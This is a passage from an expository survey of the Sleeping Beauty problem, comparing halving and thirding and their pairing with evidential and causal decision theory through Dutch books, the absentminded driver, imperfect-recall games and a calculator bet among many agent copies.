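A double halver can deny that Beauty should conditionalise on "today is Monday" in the ordinary way. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom 2006) defends a version of double halving and argues that it only appears to violate conditionalisation. As Titelbaum presents the argument, Beauty learns both that it is Monday and that someone has told her so, and there is no reason to think that her earlier credence in heads given both facts was above 1/2. Titelbaum answers that Beauty was already certain that someone would tell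 her the day. She therefore learns from the second fact only that some time has passed, and including it in his model changes nothing.

This reply will not persuade someone who rejects Titelbaum's model and follows Meacham's steps. The strongest evidence against double halving comes from cases where Beauty also receives a little ordinary information.

### Coloured paper and extra coins

In Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", a friend on the experimental team rolls a fair die. If the result is odd, he puts red paper in Beauty's room on Monday and blue paper on Tuesday. If it is even, he reverses the order. Beauty wakes up and sees red paper. Before the experiment, four worlds were equally likely, one for each combination of heads or tails with an odd or even roll. The red paper rules out heads with an even roll, because in that world she would have been awake only on the blue day. The coin landed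 heads in one of the three remaining worlds, so the double halver's credence in heads falls to 1/3.

Blue paper would have had the same effect. A double halver who has woken but not yet opened her eyes has credence 1/2 in heads, and knows that it will drop to 1/3 whichever colour she sees. Titelbaum concludes that her credence should already have been 1/3. He points out that if Beauty follows the double-halving rule, even a fly in the room or an experimenter's cough can affect her credence in heads.

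Suppose that each awakening has a random feature with k equally likely values, independent of the coin and of any other awakening. Whatever value Beauty observes is more likely to occur at least once if there are two awakenings than if there is one. Double halving then gives heads a credence of k/(3k − 1), which is 1/2 for one value, 2/5 for two, and about 0.334 for a hundred. In any realistic experiment, where no two mornings are exactly alike, a double halver would have almost the same credence as a thirder.

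Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, gives a counterexample in which Beauty always wakes on both days. The experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she can't tell the coins or the days apart. She wakes, sees heads, and must decide how confident to be that the two coins landed the same way.

Double halving gives Beauty a credence of 1/3 that the coins match, because seeing heads rules out only the world with two tails, and the coins match in only one of the three equally likely worlds that remain. The obvious answer is 1/2, since seeing one fair coin gives her no evidence about whether the other matches it. Seeing tails would also have led her to 1/3. If the experimenters then tell her the day, her credence returns to 1/2, as she knew it would. Self-doubt can't excuse this violation of reflection,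 as it might for the traveller to Shangri-La, because Beauty neither sleeps nor forgets anything between seeing the coin and hearing the day.

Thirding gives the obvious answer, 1/2. The world with two heads counts twice because Beauty sees heads on both days, so it gets half the total weight. Lewisian halving also gives 1/2, because in each of the two mixed worlds she sees heads on only one of her two awakenings.

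In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) aim to refute every kind of halving by adding a second coin to the original puzzle. If the first coin lands heads, the second determines whether Beauty's only awakening is on Monday or on Tuesday. The second coin seems irrelevant to the first, so a halver should still have credence 1/2 that the first landed heads. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she can rule out heads with a Tuesday awakening. That leaves 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for heads, or 1/3 for heads after rescaling. Learning that it is Tuesday would also lead her to 1/3. According to Button and colleagues, anyone whose credence would be 1/3 whichever answer they learned should have credence 1/3 already.

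A double halver has to reject this principle. A Lewisian halver can accept it and deny that learning the day would lead Beauty to 1/3. If she learns that it is Monday, Lewisian halving reduces the weight of the tails world from 1/2 to 1/4, because only one of its two awakenings is on a Monday, and the weight of heads stays at 1/2.

Button and colleagues also give a statistical argument, with 40,000 numbered coins. Beauty wakes on both days and sees a screen of numbers each time. The number of each coin that landed heads appears on one of the two days, chosen at random, and the numbers of coins that landed tails never appear. On either day, about 10,000 numbers appear and 30,000 are missing. About 10,000 of the missing coins landed heads, so if Beauty picks a missing coin at random, her credence that it landed heads should be about 1/3. For any one coin, the results of the others are irrelevant.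 Button and colleagues argue that it also makes no difference whether Beauty sleeps through a day or spends it awake knowing the result. If so, 1/3 is the right answer in the original puzzle too.

Lewisian halving gives 1/3 for the missing coin, so its defender must say that being asleep is relevantly different from being awake and informed. Conitzer's two-coin case shows the same problem. If the experimenters wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed heads, her Lewisian credence, on seeing heads, that both coins landed heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing has changed about the mornings on which she sees heads. Her credence depends on whether she would have been awake on a day when the coin landed tails, which she could easily have told apart from her actual situation.

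### Betting against 2/3

Kai Draper and Joel Pust, as Conitzer reports, pointed out a further problem for Lewisian halving. A bookmaker can exploit the rise in Beauty's credence in heads, from 1/2 on Sunday to 2/3 on Monday, with just two bets. For example, on Sunday Beauty pays $50 for a ticket that returns $100 if the coin lands tails. On Monday, after learning the day, she pays $66 for a ticket that returns $100 if it lands heads. She has spent $116 and will collect $100 however the coin lands. She knows what day it is when she makes each bet, and she forgets nothing in between.

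A thirder's credence in heads also changes, from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking. Schwarz (2025) describes a pair of bets that exploits this change in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays her $8 on heads and costs her $7 on tails. On Monday, before learning the day, she accepts one that costs her $9 on heads and pays her $6 on tails. She loses $1 either way. But the bookmaker has to offer the second bet on Monday and not on Tuesday, which requires information that Beauty lacks. She might work out from the offer that it is Monday, and then refuse. Bookmakers can avoid these problems by offering bets at every awakening, but the outcome then depends on whether Beauty follows EDT or CDT.

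### Beliefs that move forward in time

The rules so far tell Beauty how to work out her credences when she wakes. One can also ask how her Sunday beliefs should turn into her Monday beliefs. Schwarz, in *Belief update*, describes updating as a process with two steps. Each centred world first passes its credence on to its successor, the next point in the same individual's life at which an update takes place. The agent then conditionalises the shifted credences on the new evidence E:

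new P(A) = old P(A will be true after the update | E will be true after the update)

On this account, someone who knows on Sunday that she will next update on Monday will then become certain that it is Monday, without first having to estimate how much time has passed. Schwarz gives the example of a patient about to go into a coma. She is 90% confident that the coma will last a week and 10% confident that it will last a day. She also knows that when she wakes it will feel as if only a day or two has passed. She should ignore the feeling and remain 90% confident that the coma lasted a week. If she used her sense of time to decide how far to shift her beliefs, she would wrongly become confident that it lasted a day.

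For Beauty, this rule leads to what Schwarz calls steadfast halving. On Sunday she is certain that she will next wake on Monday, so she wakes with credence 1/2 in heads and credence 1 that it is Monday. If the coin landed tails, the experimenters reset her mind on Monday night, so she wakes on Tuesday equally certain that it is Monday.

Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, had suggested that puzzles like this one mix self-location with separate issues, such as whether beliefs that an agent no longer has access to should constrain its present ones. In his 2025 paper, Schwarz treats Beauty as an otherwise ideal agent who may be forced to lose information. If the coin lands tails, she can't carry her Monday beliefs forward to Tuesday. He asks which waking credences she should choose on Sunday to make her future beliefs as accurate as possible, given that she will have the same credences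 on both days if the coin lands tails. Writing A(c, w) for the accuracy of credences c in centred world w, he proposes to maximise:

1/2 × A(c, heads-and-Monday) + 1/4 × A(c, tails-and-Monday) + 1/4 × A(c, tails-and-Tuesday)

If the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, the best credences equal these weights. Beauty should therefore have credence 1/2 in heads, and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, as Lewis thought. The weights of 1/4 come from averaging the accuracy of the two tails awakenings. If their accuracies are added instead, each tails awakening gets a weight of 1/2, the same as the heads awakening, and the best credence in heads is 1/3. On this approach, Lewisian halvers and thirders disagree about whether to average or to add.

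Schwarz favours averaging because of cases where people divide. In one, a machine will scan and destroy Fred's body while he sleeps, then recreate it on one moon if a coin lands heads and on two moons if it lands tails. If Fred updates by adding, he will wake up 2/3 confident of tails. The same rule would make someone unsure about a version of quantum mechanics on which people constantly divide grow more and more confident of it without any relevant evidence, which Schwarz thinks is wrong.

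He nevertheless agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. But he rejects the assumption that rational credences always match present evidence. Conditionalisation also requires agents to preserve what they learned earlier, and he thinks the same concern should guide an agent who can't preserve everything. He accepts that bookmakers can exploit a halver, and regards this as a predictable result of being unable to update ideally. On this view, the puzzle has lasted because thirders ask what Beauty's evidence supports, while halvers ask how her Sunday beliefs should change.

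### Beauty's dreams

Terry Horgan popularised a simple argument for thirding that starts with four equally likely combinations of coin result and day. Being awake rules out heads-and-Tuesday, which leaves three combinations, only one of which has heads. Pust objected that Beauty can't have any credence in heads-and-Tuesday to begin with, because she would be unconscious if it were true.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, answers by adding lucid dreams to the case. Early on both Monday and Tuesday, before the experimenters would wake her, Beauty has a dream in which she knows she is dreaming and can reason normally. She can't tell which day it is, because the experimenters erase her memory of Monday. She has the dream however the coin lands, so her credence in heads should still be 1/2. Some of that credence must go to heads-and-Tuesday, so her credence p in heads-and-Monday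 is below 1/2.

When the experimenters wake her, she learns that today is a day on which they do so, which rules out heads-and-Tuesday. The truth of this claim hasn't changed since her dream. Lewisian halvers are willing to conditionalise on "today is Monday", and so should be willing to conditionalise on this too:

P(heads) = p / (p + 1/2)

Since p is below 1/2, so is the result. If Beauty also considers the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, p is 1/4 and her credence in heads is 1/3. Ackermans acknowledges that the argument doesn't refute double halving. Under that rule, waking excludes no world, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

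A Lewisian halver might reply that the original Beauty didn't dream, but the dream contains no evidence about the coin, so anyone who thinks that Beauty's evidence determines her credences must give the same answer with or without it. Schwarz doesn't think this, so Ackermans also examines his averaging rule and finds that its result depends on when the experimenters erase Beauty's memory. In Lewis's version they erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands, in Elga's they erase her memory of every awakening, and in Schwarz's they erase her memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails.

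| What the experimenters erase | Awakenings averaged if heads | Awakenings averaged if tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, only if tails | Monday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/2 |
| Monday, in either case | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/3 |
| Every awakening | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | 3/7 |

The rule averages over every awakening at which Beauty updates directly from her Sunday beliefs. If she has forgotten Monday and slept through Tuesday, the average includes Wednesday, when the experiment is over. She can tell Wednesday from the other days, so it is hard to see why it should affect what she believes on Monday. In a more extreme case, the experimenters wake her on a million days if the coin lands tails, erase her memory of each awakening, and tell her the date immediately on every day except the first two. On Monday, before she knows the day,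 averaging gives her credence 0.999998 in heads.

The dream argument doesn't work against Schwarz's own version of the experiment. In that version, if the coin landed heads, Beauty would remember Monday when she dreamed on Tuesday. If she found no such memory while dreaming, she could rule out that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday before she woke.

Ackermans also suggests repairing the rule by averaging only over awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart. This gives 1/2 for all three ways of erasing her memory. In Lewis's version, however, it gives 1/3 if she has dreams, even though the dreams tell her nothing about the coin. The repaired rule also counts only the accuracy of her beliefs immediately after she wakes. If she gives equal weight to her accuracy after hearing that it is Monday, and measures accuracy by the Brier score, her best waking credence in heads is about 0.42. Adding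 the accuracy of the awakenings gives 1/3 whether or not she counts this later stage. Schwarz doesn't propose to score later stages, and says he has no fully general rule for doing so.

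## Bets across repeated awakenings

We can usually infer someone's credence from the bets she accepts. If she will pay up to $33 for a ticket that returns $100 on heads, her credence in heads seems to be about 1/3. The inference fails for Beauty, who may wake twice with the same evidence and so make the same purchase twice. What she should pay depends on her credence and on whether she takes the other purchase into account when she evaluates this one, and EDT and CDT differ on whether she should.

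### One ticket at every awakening

Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (2008), considers a ticket that is sold at every awakening, costs $40 and returns $100 if the coin landed heads. A Beauty who always buys gains $60 on heads and loses $40 twice on tails. Suppose her credence in heads is 1/2.

If she follows EDT, she considers what would be true if she bought the ticket now. Her evidence, desires and way of deciding are the same at both awakenings, so buying now is conclusive evidence that she also buys at the other awakening, if there is one. The expected value of buying is therefore 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $80 = −$10, and she refuses.

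If she follows CDT, she holds fixed whatever she does at the other awakening, because her present choice can't affect it. Any loss from the other purchase occurs whether or not she buys now, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Buying now raises her expected payoff by 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $40 = $10, so she accepts.

The same reasoning gives the highest price that each kind of agent would pay for the ticket:

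| Decision theory | Credence in heads | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | $50.00 |
| CDT | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| EDT | 1/2 | $33.33 |
| EDT | 1/3 | $20.00 |

On Sunday, Beauty can also calculate the value of buying the ticket at every awakening. At price c, this policy is worth 1/2 × ($100 − c) − 1/2 × 2c, which is positive if c is below $33.33. Two of the four agents, the thirder who follows CDT and the halver who follows EDT, buy exactly when the policy has positive value, so an observer could not tell from Beauty's $33.33 limit which of the two she was. Rees suggests in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* that betting odds, rather than credences, guide rational action in such cases. But credences still help to determine the odds in every row of the table.

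### The Briggs and Hitchcock books

A bookmaker who offers Beauty a bet on Monday but not on Tuesday uses information that she lacks. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, avoided this problem by having the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty. The bookmaker can't tell the days apart either, so he must offer the same bet at every awakening. Briggs adds that it matters whether the bets are offered as Beauty expects, not what the bookmaker knows, since he could deceive her unwittingly.

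Briggs constructed a book against thirders who follow EDT. Let e be a small sum, such as ten cents, that makes each bet slightly better than fair. Amounts are in dollars:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | +15 + 2e | −15 + e |
| Bet at each awakening | −20 + e | +5 + e |
| Total | −5 + 3e | −5 + 3e |

The total for tails includes the awakening bet twice. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, so the first bet is worth 1.5e to her and she accepts it. When she wakes, thirding gives her credence 1/3 in heads, and EDT tells her to count the winnings from both awakenings if the coin landed tails. The second bet is then worth

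1/3 × (−20 + e) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + e) = 5e/3.

She accepts this too, and loses 5 − 3e whether the coin landed heads or tails. Her mistake, if it is one, is counting the extra awakening twice. Thirding doubles the weight of tails because she wakes twice after tails, and EDT then doubles the payoff for the same reason.

A thirder who follows CDT gives tails twice the weight of heads but counts only one of the two tails payoffs. She values the awakening bet at 1/3 × (−20 + e) + 2/3 × (5 + e), or about −3.33 + e, so she refuses it. A double halver who follows EDT weights heads and tails equally and counts both tails payoffs. She values the bet at 1/2 × (−20 + e) + 1/2 × 2 × (5 + e) = −5 + 1.5e, and also refuses it. Both hold only the Sunday bet, which they may win.

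Hitchcock's Dutch book, in Briggs's version, gives halvers who follow CDT a sure loss. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays −15 + 2e on heads and +15 + e on tails. At each awakening, the bookmaker offers her a bet that pays +10 + e on heads and −10 + e on tails. She has credence 1/2 in heads and considers one awakening at a time, so she values this second bet at e and accepts. Leaving out the e terms, she loses 15 and wins 10 if the coin landed heads, and wins 15 and loses 10 twice if it landed tails. With those terms included, her net loss is 5 − 3e in both cases.

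The next table gives the value of each awakening bet to each of the four agents, leaving out the small terms in e except where they decide the matter:

| Agent | −20 on heads, +5 on tails | +10 on heads, −10 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | −3.33, refuses | −3.33, refuses |
| EDT with double halving | −5, refuses | −5, refuses |
| EDT with thirding | +5e/3, accepts | −10, refuses |
| CDT with double halving | −7.5, refuses | +e, accepts |

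Frank Arntzenius had already noticed in 2002 that a halver can avoid a Dutch book of Hitchcock's kind by following EDT. This doesn't protect Lewisian halvers, because Draper and Pust's second bet against them comes after Beauty has learned that it is Monday. She has that evidence only once in either world, so EDT and CDT agree about the bet.

### Why two of the pairings are safe

The table reflects a general pattern. As before, P(w) is the prior credence in world w, and n(w) is the number of awakenings in w with Beauty's present evidence. Let X(w) be the payoff of accepting a bet at one of them. CDT with thirding weights each world by P(w) × n(w) and counts the payoff X(w). EDT with double halving weights the same world by P(w) and counts the total payoff n(w) × X(w). Both agents therefore accept the bet if and only if

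Σ P(w) × n(w) × X(w) > 0.

This sum is the bet's expected total payoff over the whole experiment under the prior. If every bet in a set has a positive expected total, so does the set, which therefore can't lose money in every world. EDT with thirding replaces n(w) in the formula with n(w)², and CDT with double halving omits n(w).

Briggs proves that causal decision theorists who are thirders and evidential decision theorists who are halvers are immune to Dutch books. The proof compares their bets to those of an imaginary agent who bets only once in each world. It assumes that the real agent bets the same way at all awakenings it can't tell apart, that accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin, and that accepting has no effects besides the stated payoff. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halvers.

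According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), the result for EDT holds only if Beauty's choice matches the choices made in exactly her epistemic situation, and no others, and she cares about the payoffs there as much as her own. If she didn't care on Monday what she lost on Tuesday, she would have no reason to double the tails payoff. If her choice is also evidence about what she does when her evidence is different, a bookmaker can exploit EDT under either update rule.

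Another argument for thirding concerns how much to stake. The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing the share of one's wealth to bet so that it grows as fast as possible in the long run. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, shows that Beauty achieves the highest expected growth rate by applying this rule with a thirder's credences. For instance, suppose that she can bet on tails at even odds whenever she wakes, and stakes a share f of her wealth. The expected logarithm of her wealth then grows by

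1/2 × ln(1 − f) + 1/2 × 2 × ln(1 + f),

which is greatest when f is 1/3. That is also what the Kelly criterion prescribes for a single bet by someone with credence 2/3 in tails. However, a double halver who follows EDT and values money logarithmically would maximise the same formula and stake the same third. Growth rates, like Dutch books, support thirding only for those who evaluate one awakening at a time.

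### Whether the loss is a sign of irrationality

Schwarz denies that Hitchcock's book gives a causal decision theorist any reason to become a thirder. He compares Beauty to someone playing a game with her clone. Each player has a box, and a coin toss determines whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. A player who opens a full box keeps the money. If the boxes are empty, she pays $40 if she opens hers and $40 if her clone opens the other. Whatever the clone does, opening her box raises her expected winnings by $10. Yet if both players open their boxes, each can expect to lose $10, whereas leaving both closed would lose them nothing.

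This is a prisoner's dilemma between two players who are certain to make the same choice, and it has the same payoffs as Beauty's $40 ticket. CDT recommends opening the box and buying the ticket. The bookmaker makes Beauty's expected loss certain by selling her another bet on Sunday, which costs $65 and pays $140 on tails. She then loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. But if she refused the ticket at one awakening and bought it at the other, her expected loss would be $15. Schwarz concludes that she does as well as she can at each awakening, and that the set-up penalises her for being paired with another causal decision theorist, much as Newcomb's predictor penalises two-boxers.

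A reader objected that Beauty is playing with herself, whereas a clone is someone else. Schwarz replied that it makes no difference who the other player is if the payoffs are the same. His defence will not persuade anyone who thinks that the clones should leave their boxes closed. But Hitchcock aims his argument at people who follow CDT, and they already accept similar losses in Newcomb's problem. They would need a reason to treat this loss differently before taking it as evidence that their credence in heads should be 1/3.

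Decision theory may also affect which credences Beauty should plan to have. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz asks how confident of heads she should be on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. On his account, she goes to sleep after an awakening with credence 1/2 in heads, 1/4 in tails-and-Monday and 1/4 in tails-and-Tuesday. In the tails-and-Monday case, her plan for the next morning will have no effect, because the experimenters are about to reset her mind. If she ignores that case, she should plan for a credence of 2/3 in heads. But if she follows EDT, she can expect to make the same plan at every awakening, so that plan will determine her Wednesday credence whether the coin landed heads or tails. Heads and tails each have probability 1/2, so she should plan for a credence of 1/2. Schwarz suspects that CDT also leads to 1/2, but doesn't see how to show this directly.

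### The absentminded driver

In Beauty's case the coin determines how often she wakes. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an agent whose own choices determine how often it has to choose. Before setting out, a driver plans his journey home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

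If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every intersection, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an intersection, he considers it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. He wants to abandon his plan, although he knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences haven't changed. If he then realises that the same reasoning would have made him exit at the first intersection, he concludes that he must still be there and should continue after all. That returns him to his original plan, and the argument for exiting applies again.

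He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the plan is worth

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best value of p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein include John Isbell's proof that randomising in this way can benefit an agent only if it may face the same situation more than once without being able to tell the occasions apart.

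Suppose the driver has adopted this plan and reaches an intersection. He always reaches the first, and reaches the second with probability 2/3. A thirder weights the two accordingly and has credence 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 that he is at the first. If he also follows CDT, he assumes that he will stick to his plan at any later intersection. His two options are then worth the same:

exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

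continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan and no reason to prefer it to exiting now. But 2/3 is the only probability of continuing that leaves him indifferent. If he had planned on a higher probability, he would now prefer to exit, and if he had planned on a lower one, he would now prefer to continue.

The outcome is different if he assumes that the probability he chooses now will also govern any later intersection. Let α be his credence that he is at the first. Then a choice of p is worth

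α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α at 3/5, the best choice is to continue with probability 1/3, half the probability he planned. The only plan he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which is the plan that EDT combined with thirding recommends. Its expected payoff, calculated from the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he would expect from his original plan.

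This calculation holds α fixed while the driver considers different values of p. Strictly, an EDT agent should also treat his choice of p as evidence about what he did at any earlier intersection, which makes α equal to 1/(1 + p). He would then exit with a probability of about 0.47, and his plan, evaluated from the bar, would be worth about 1.28, which is still below the optimum.

Under double halving, the driver learns nothing from reaching an intersection, because he was certain to reach one however the journey ended. If he follows EDT, he therefore values each p at U(p), as he did in the bar, and chooses 2/3. If he follows CDT and starts with that plan, he prefers to continue. He divides his credence that the journey includes both intersections equally between being at the first and being at the second, which makes him 2/3 confident that he is at the first. Continuing is then worth 5/3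 and exiting 4/3. He is indifferent only if he plans to continue about 74% of the time.

| Pairing | Probability of exiting | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with double halving | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT with double halving | 0.26 | 1.32 |
| EDT with thirding, α held fixed | 5/9 | 1.19 |

The paper appeared in a journal symposium alongside several replies, which Piccione and Rubinstein reviewed in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that the driver controls only what he does at his current intersection, and can coordinate the two choices only while still in the bar. Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two agents who each take the other's behaviour as given. Both approaches support exiting with probability 1/3. Barton Lipman described the alternative in which the new choice also applies at later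 intersections, which leads to exiting with probability 5/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein thought both assumptions were reasonable but that neither was required. They asked why the driver should regard a change of mind as a single event when he knows that he may soon be in identical circumstances. They also imagined that he runs a program at each intersection to calculate the probability with which he should exit, and may then replace it with another program. If the program outputs the plan that was best when he was in the bar, some replacements will seem better to him. He would never want to replace a program that output an exit probability of 5/9.

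That test assumes a thirder's beliefs. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out in the symposium that a thirder's expected payoff rises from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at the first intersection he meets, even though he knew he would reach one. He would then refuse an offer of 4/3 to abandon the journey, although he had considered it fair in the bar. Under double halving, the value of a fixed plan doesn't change. So a driver who thinks his choice applies at both intersections can still endorse the original plan if he isn't a thirder.

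### The general formulas and the theorem

Game theorists call a group of decision points that an agent can't tell apart an information set. The driver's two intersections form one such set. Let P(h) be the probability that the agent reaches decision point h if it follows its policy, and P(z) the probability that events end in outcome z. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define the two update rules for an agent at information set I as follows:

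Generalised thirding: P(I am at h | I) = P(h) / Fr(I), for each h in I

Generalised double halving: P(z | I) = P(z) / P(I) if the path to z passes through I, and 0 otherwise

Here Fr(I) is the expected number of visits to I, and P(I) is the probability of visiting it at least once. Under the driver's best plan, Fr(I) = 5/3 and P(I) = 1. For an outcome z, thirding multiplies P(z) by the number of times the path to z passes through I, then divides by Fr(I). If no path passes through I twice, Fr(I) equals P(I) and the rules agree.

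A policy is an equilibrium if the agent would not want to change what it does at any information set that it might reach, given that it follows the policy at all the others. Under EDT, the agent assumes that a change will apply to every visit to the set. Under CDT, it considers a change at the present visit only. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved that:

- every ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium of EDT with generalised double halving;
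- every equilibrium of EDT with generalised double halving is an equilibrium of CDT with generalised thirding.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown that optimal policies are equilibria of the second kind.

To see why the first part holds, consider an agent at I that follows EDT and double halving, and is thinking of switching to act a. It adds up the utility of each outcome whose path passes through I, weighted by the outcome's probability under the changed policy, and divides by P(I). The switch affects neither P(I) nor the expected payoff from outcomes that avoid I, because the agent acts differently only after reaching I. Multiplying the agent's result by P(I) and adding that payoff gives the changed policy's prior expected utility. The agent therefore ranks its acts at I in the same order as the prior expected utilities of the corresponding policies, and can't improve on a policy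 that was already the best.

For the second part, let U be the prior expected utility of the policy, and consider how fast it rises as the agent makes act a slightly more probable at I. Tewolde and colleagues show that

rate of increase of U = Fr(I) × (expected utility of a under CDT with thirding).

In the driver example, a thirder who follows CDT calculates the advantage of continuing over exiting as (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). Multiplying this by the expected number of visits, 1 + p, gives 4 − 6p, the slope of U(p). If no change at I can improve the policy, no small change can either, so an equilibrium of the first kind is also one of the second.

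The theorem covers choices that match because the agent makes them on identical evidence, but not Newcomb problems in which the predictor works without an exact copy of the agent.

### Equilibria that are not optimal

Neither part of the theorem holds in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which the agent first chooses left, centre or right. If it goes left, it faces the same choice again without knowing that it has already chosen once. After going right on either attempt, it chooses X or Y, without knowing how many attempts it took. The agent gets 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X, 1 for going right at once and choosing Y, and nothing otherwise.

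The best policy is to go left or right with equal probability and then choose X. It is worth 1/2 × 1/2 × 5 = 5/4. Always going right and choosing Y is worth only 1, but it is still an equilibrium of EDT with double halving. As long as the agent expects to choose Y, it does best by going right, and as long as it always goes right, it does best by choosing Y. To reach the better policy, the agent would have to change its behaviour at two information sets together, and either change alone would make it worse off.

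Suppose the agent always goes centre, and would choose X if it ever had the opportunity. This policy has a payoff of 0, but it is an equilibrium of CDT with thirding because changing the choice on only one attempt can't produce both the left turn and the right turn needed for a payoff of 5. Under EDT with double halving, a change to tossing a coin between left and right would apply on both attempts, so the agent has a reason to switch and the policy is not an equilibrium.

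The gap between an equilibrium and the best policy can be arbitrarily large. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues 2024) describes an agent that chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice before making its second. It receives 1 for going left both times, 2 for going right both times, and nothing otherwise. Going left twice is an equilibrium under either theory, and would remain one if the prize for going right twice were a million. So under the pairings, an agent that starts with the best policy has no reason to abandon it, but an agent that starts with another policy may never find the best one.

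Finding the best policy can also be very hard. If an agent never forgets, algorithms can find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If the agent can forget, deciding whether any policy achieves a given expected payoff is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, including many for which nobody knows a fast method. Tewolde and colleagues study these problems partly because they expect AI systems to face them, since such systems may run as several copies or delete private data by design.

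Approximate equilibria are probably easier to find. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues show that, for a single agent and a fixed number of acts at each information set, finding an equilibrium of EDT to high precision is complete for PLS, the class of problems that one can solve by making one improvement after another until none remains, though this may take an enormous number of steps. For CDT with thirding, the corresponding class is CLS, which covers a similar search over smoothly varying quantities. Computer scientists believe that CLS is strictly smaller than PLS. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the causal approach to games with several players and proves that an equilibrium always exists. Some of these games have no equilibrium under EDT.

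Tewolde and colleagues ask whether the relative ease of finding an equilibrium of CDT with thirding is a reason to use that pairing, at least for some purposes. A program can look for an equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting the policy in the direction that increases U fastest. But if it starts from the policy of always going centre and then choosing X, no direction increases U at first, so the program stays there with a payoff of zero.

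## Counting ordinary evidence twice

Ordinary evidence, such as an instrument reading, can cause an EDT agent the same problem as Beauty's awakenings if many agents like it face the same decision, even when the agent knows exactly how many there are.

### The calculator bet

The researcher Paul Christiano imagines that someone offers him a bet that wins $1 if a mathematical statement X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. For example, X might be that some square number leaves the remainder 139,926 when divided by 314,159. His credence in X is 0.5. He checks X on a calculator that errs at random 1% of the time. It displays "true", and conditionalising raises his credence in X to 0.99.

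For someone betting alone, the bet is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. She should accept only if the possible loss is below $99.

Suppose that the universe contains N copies of the agent, each with a calculator and the same bet to consider. Christiano finds this plausible, partly because some popular interpretations of quantum mechanics imply it. He also assumes that the agent cares equally about every copy's winnings and that copies who see the same reading make the same choice.

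An updateful EDT agent that sees "true" has credence 0.99 in X. If X is true, about 0.99N copies see "true", and by accepting they win $0.99N in total. If X is false, about 0.01N copies see "true", and by accepting they lose $10N. The agent's own acceptance is evidence that all of them accept, so it values accepting at

0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ $0.88N.

It therefore takes the bet, and would do so for any possible loss below $9,801. A lone bettor would need a credence of about 0.9999 in X to accept odds near that limit.

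The policy of accepting after seeing "true" has an expected value under the prior of 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N, or about −$4.5N. Before looking at the calculator, the same agent would want to commit to refusing.

A bookmaker can make the loss certain by adding a bet before the reading, as Briggs did with Beauty. Suppose each copy first accepts a bet that loses $5 if X is true and wins $5.10 if it is false, which is slightly better than fair at a credence of 0.5. If N is large, the combined results are:

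| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the reading | −$5.00N | +$5.10N |
| Bet after seeing "true" | +$0.99N | −$10.00N |
| Total | −$4.01N | −$4.90N |

### The two places where the reading enters

The calculator's reading affects the agent's credence in X, and it also affects how many copies the agent thinks are making the same choice. Let P(x | w) be the probability of reading x in world w, and g(w) the gain or loss from accepting the bet there. About N × P(x | w) copies see x, so the value of accepting, judged from the prior, is

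Σ P(w) × N × P(x | w) × g(w) = N × P(x) × Σ P(w | x) × g(w).

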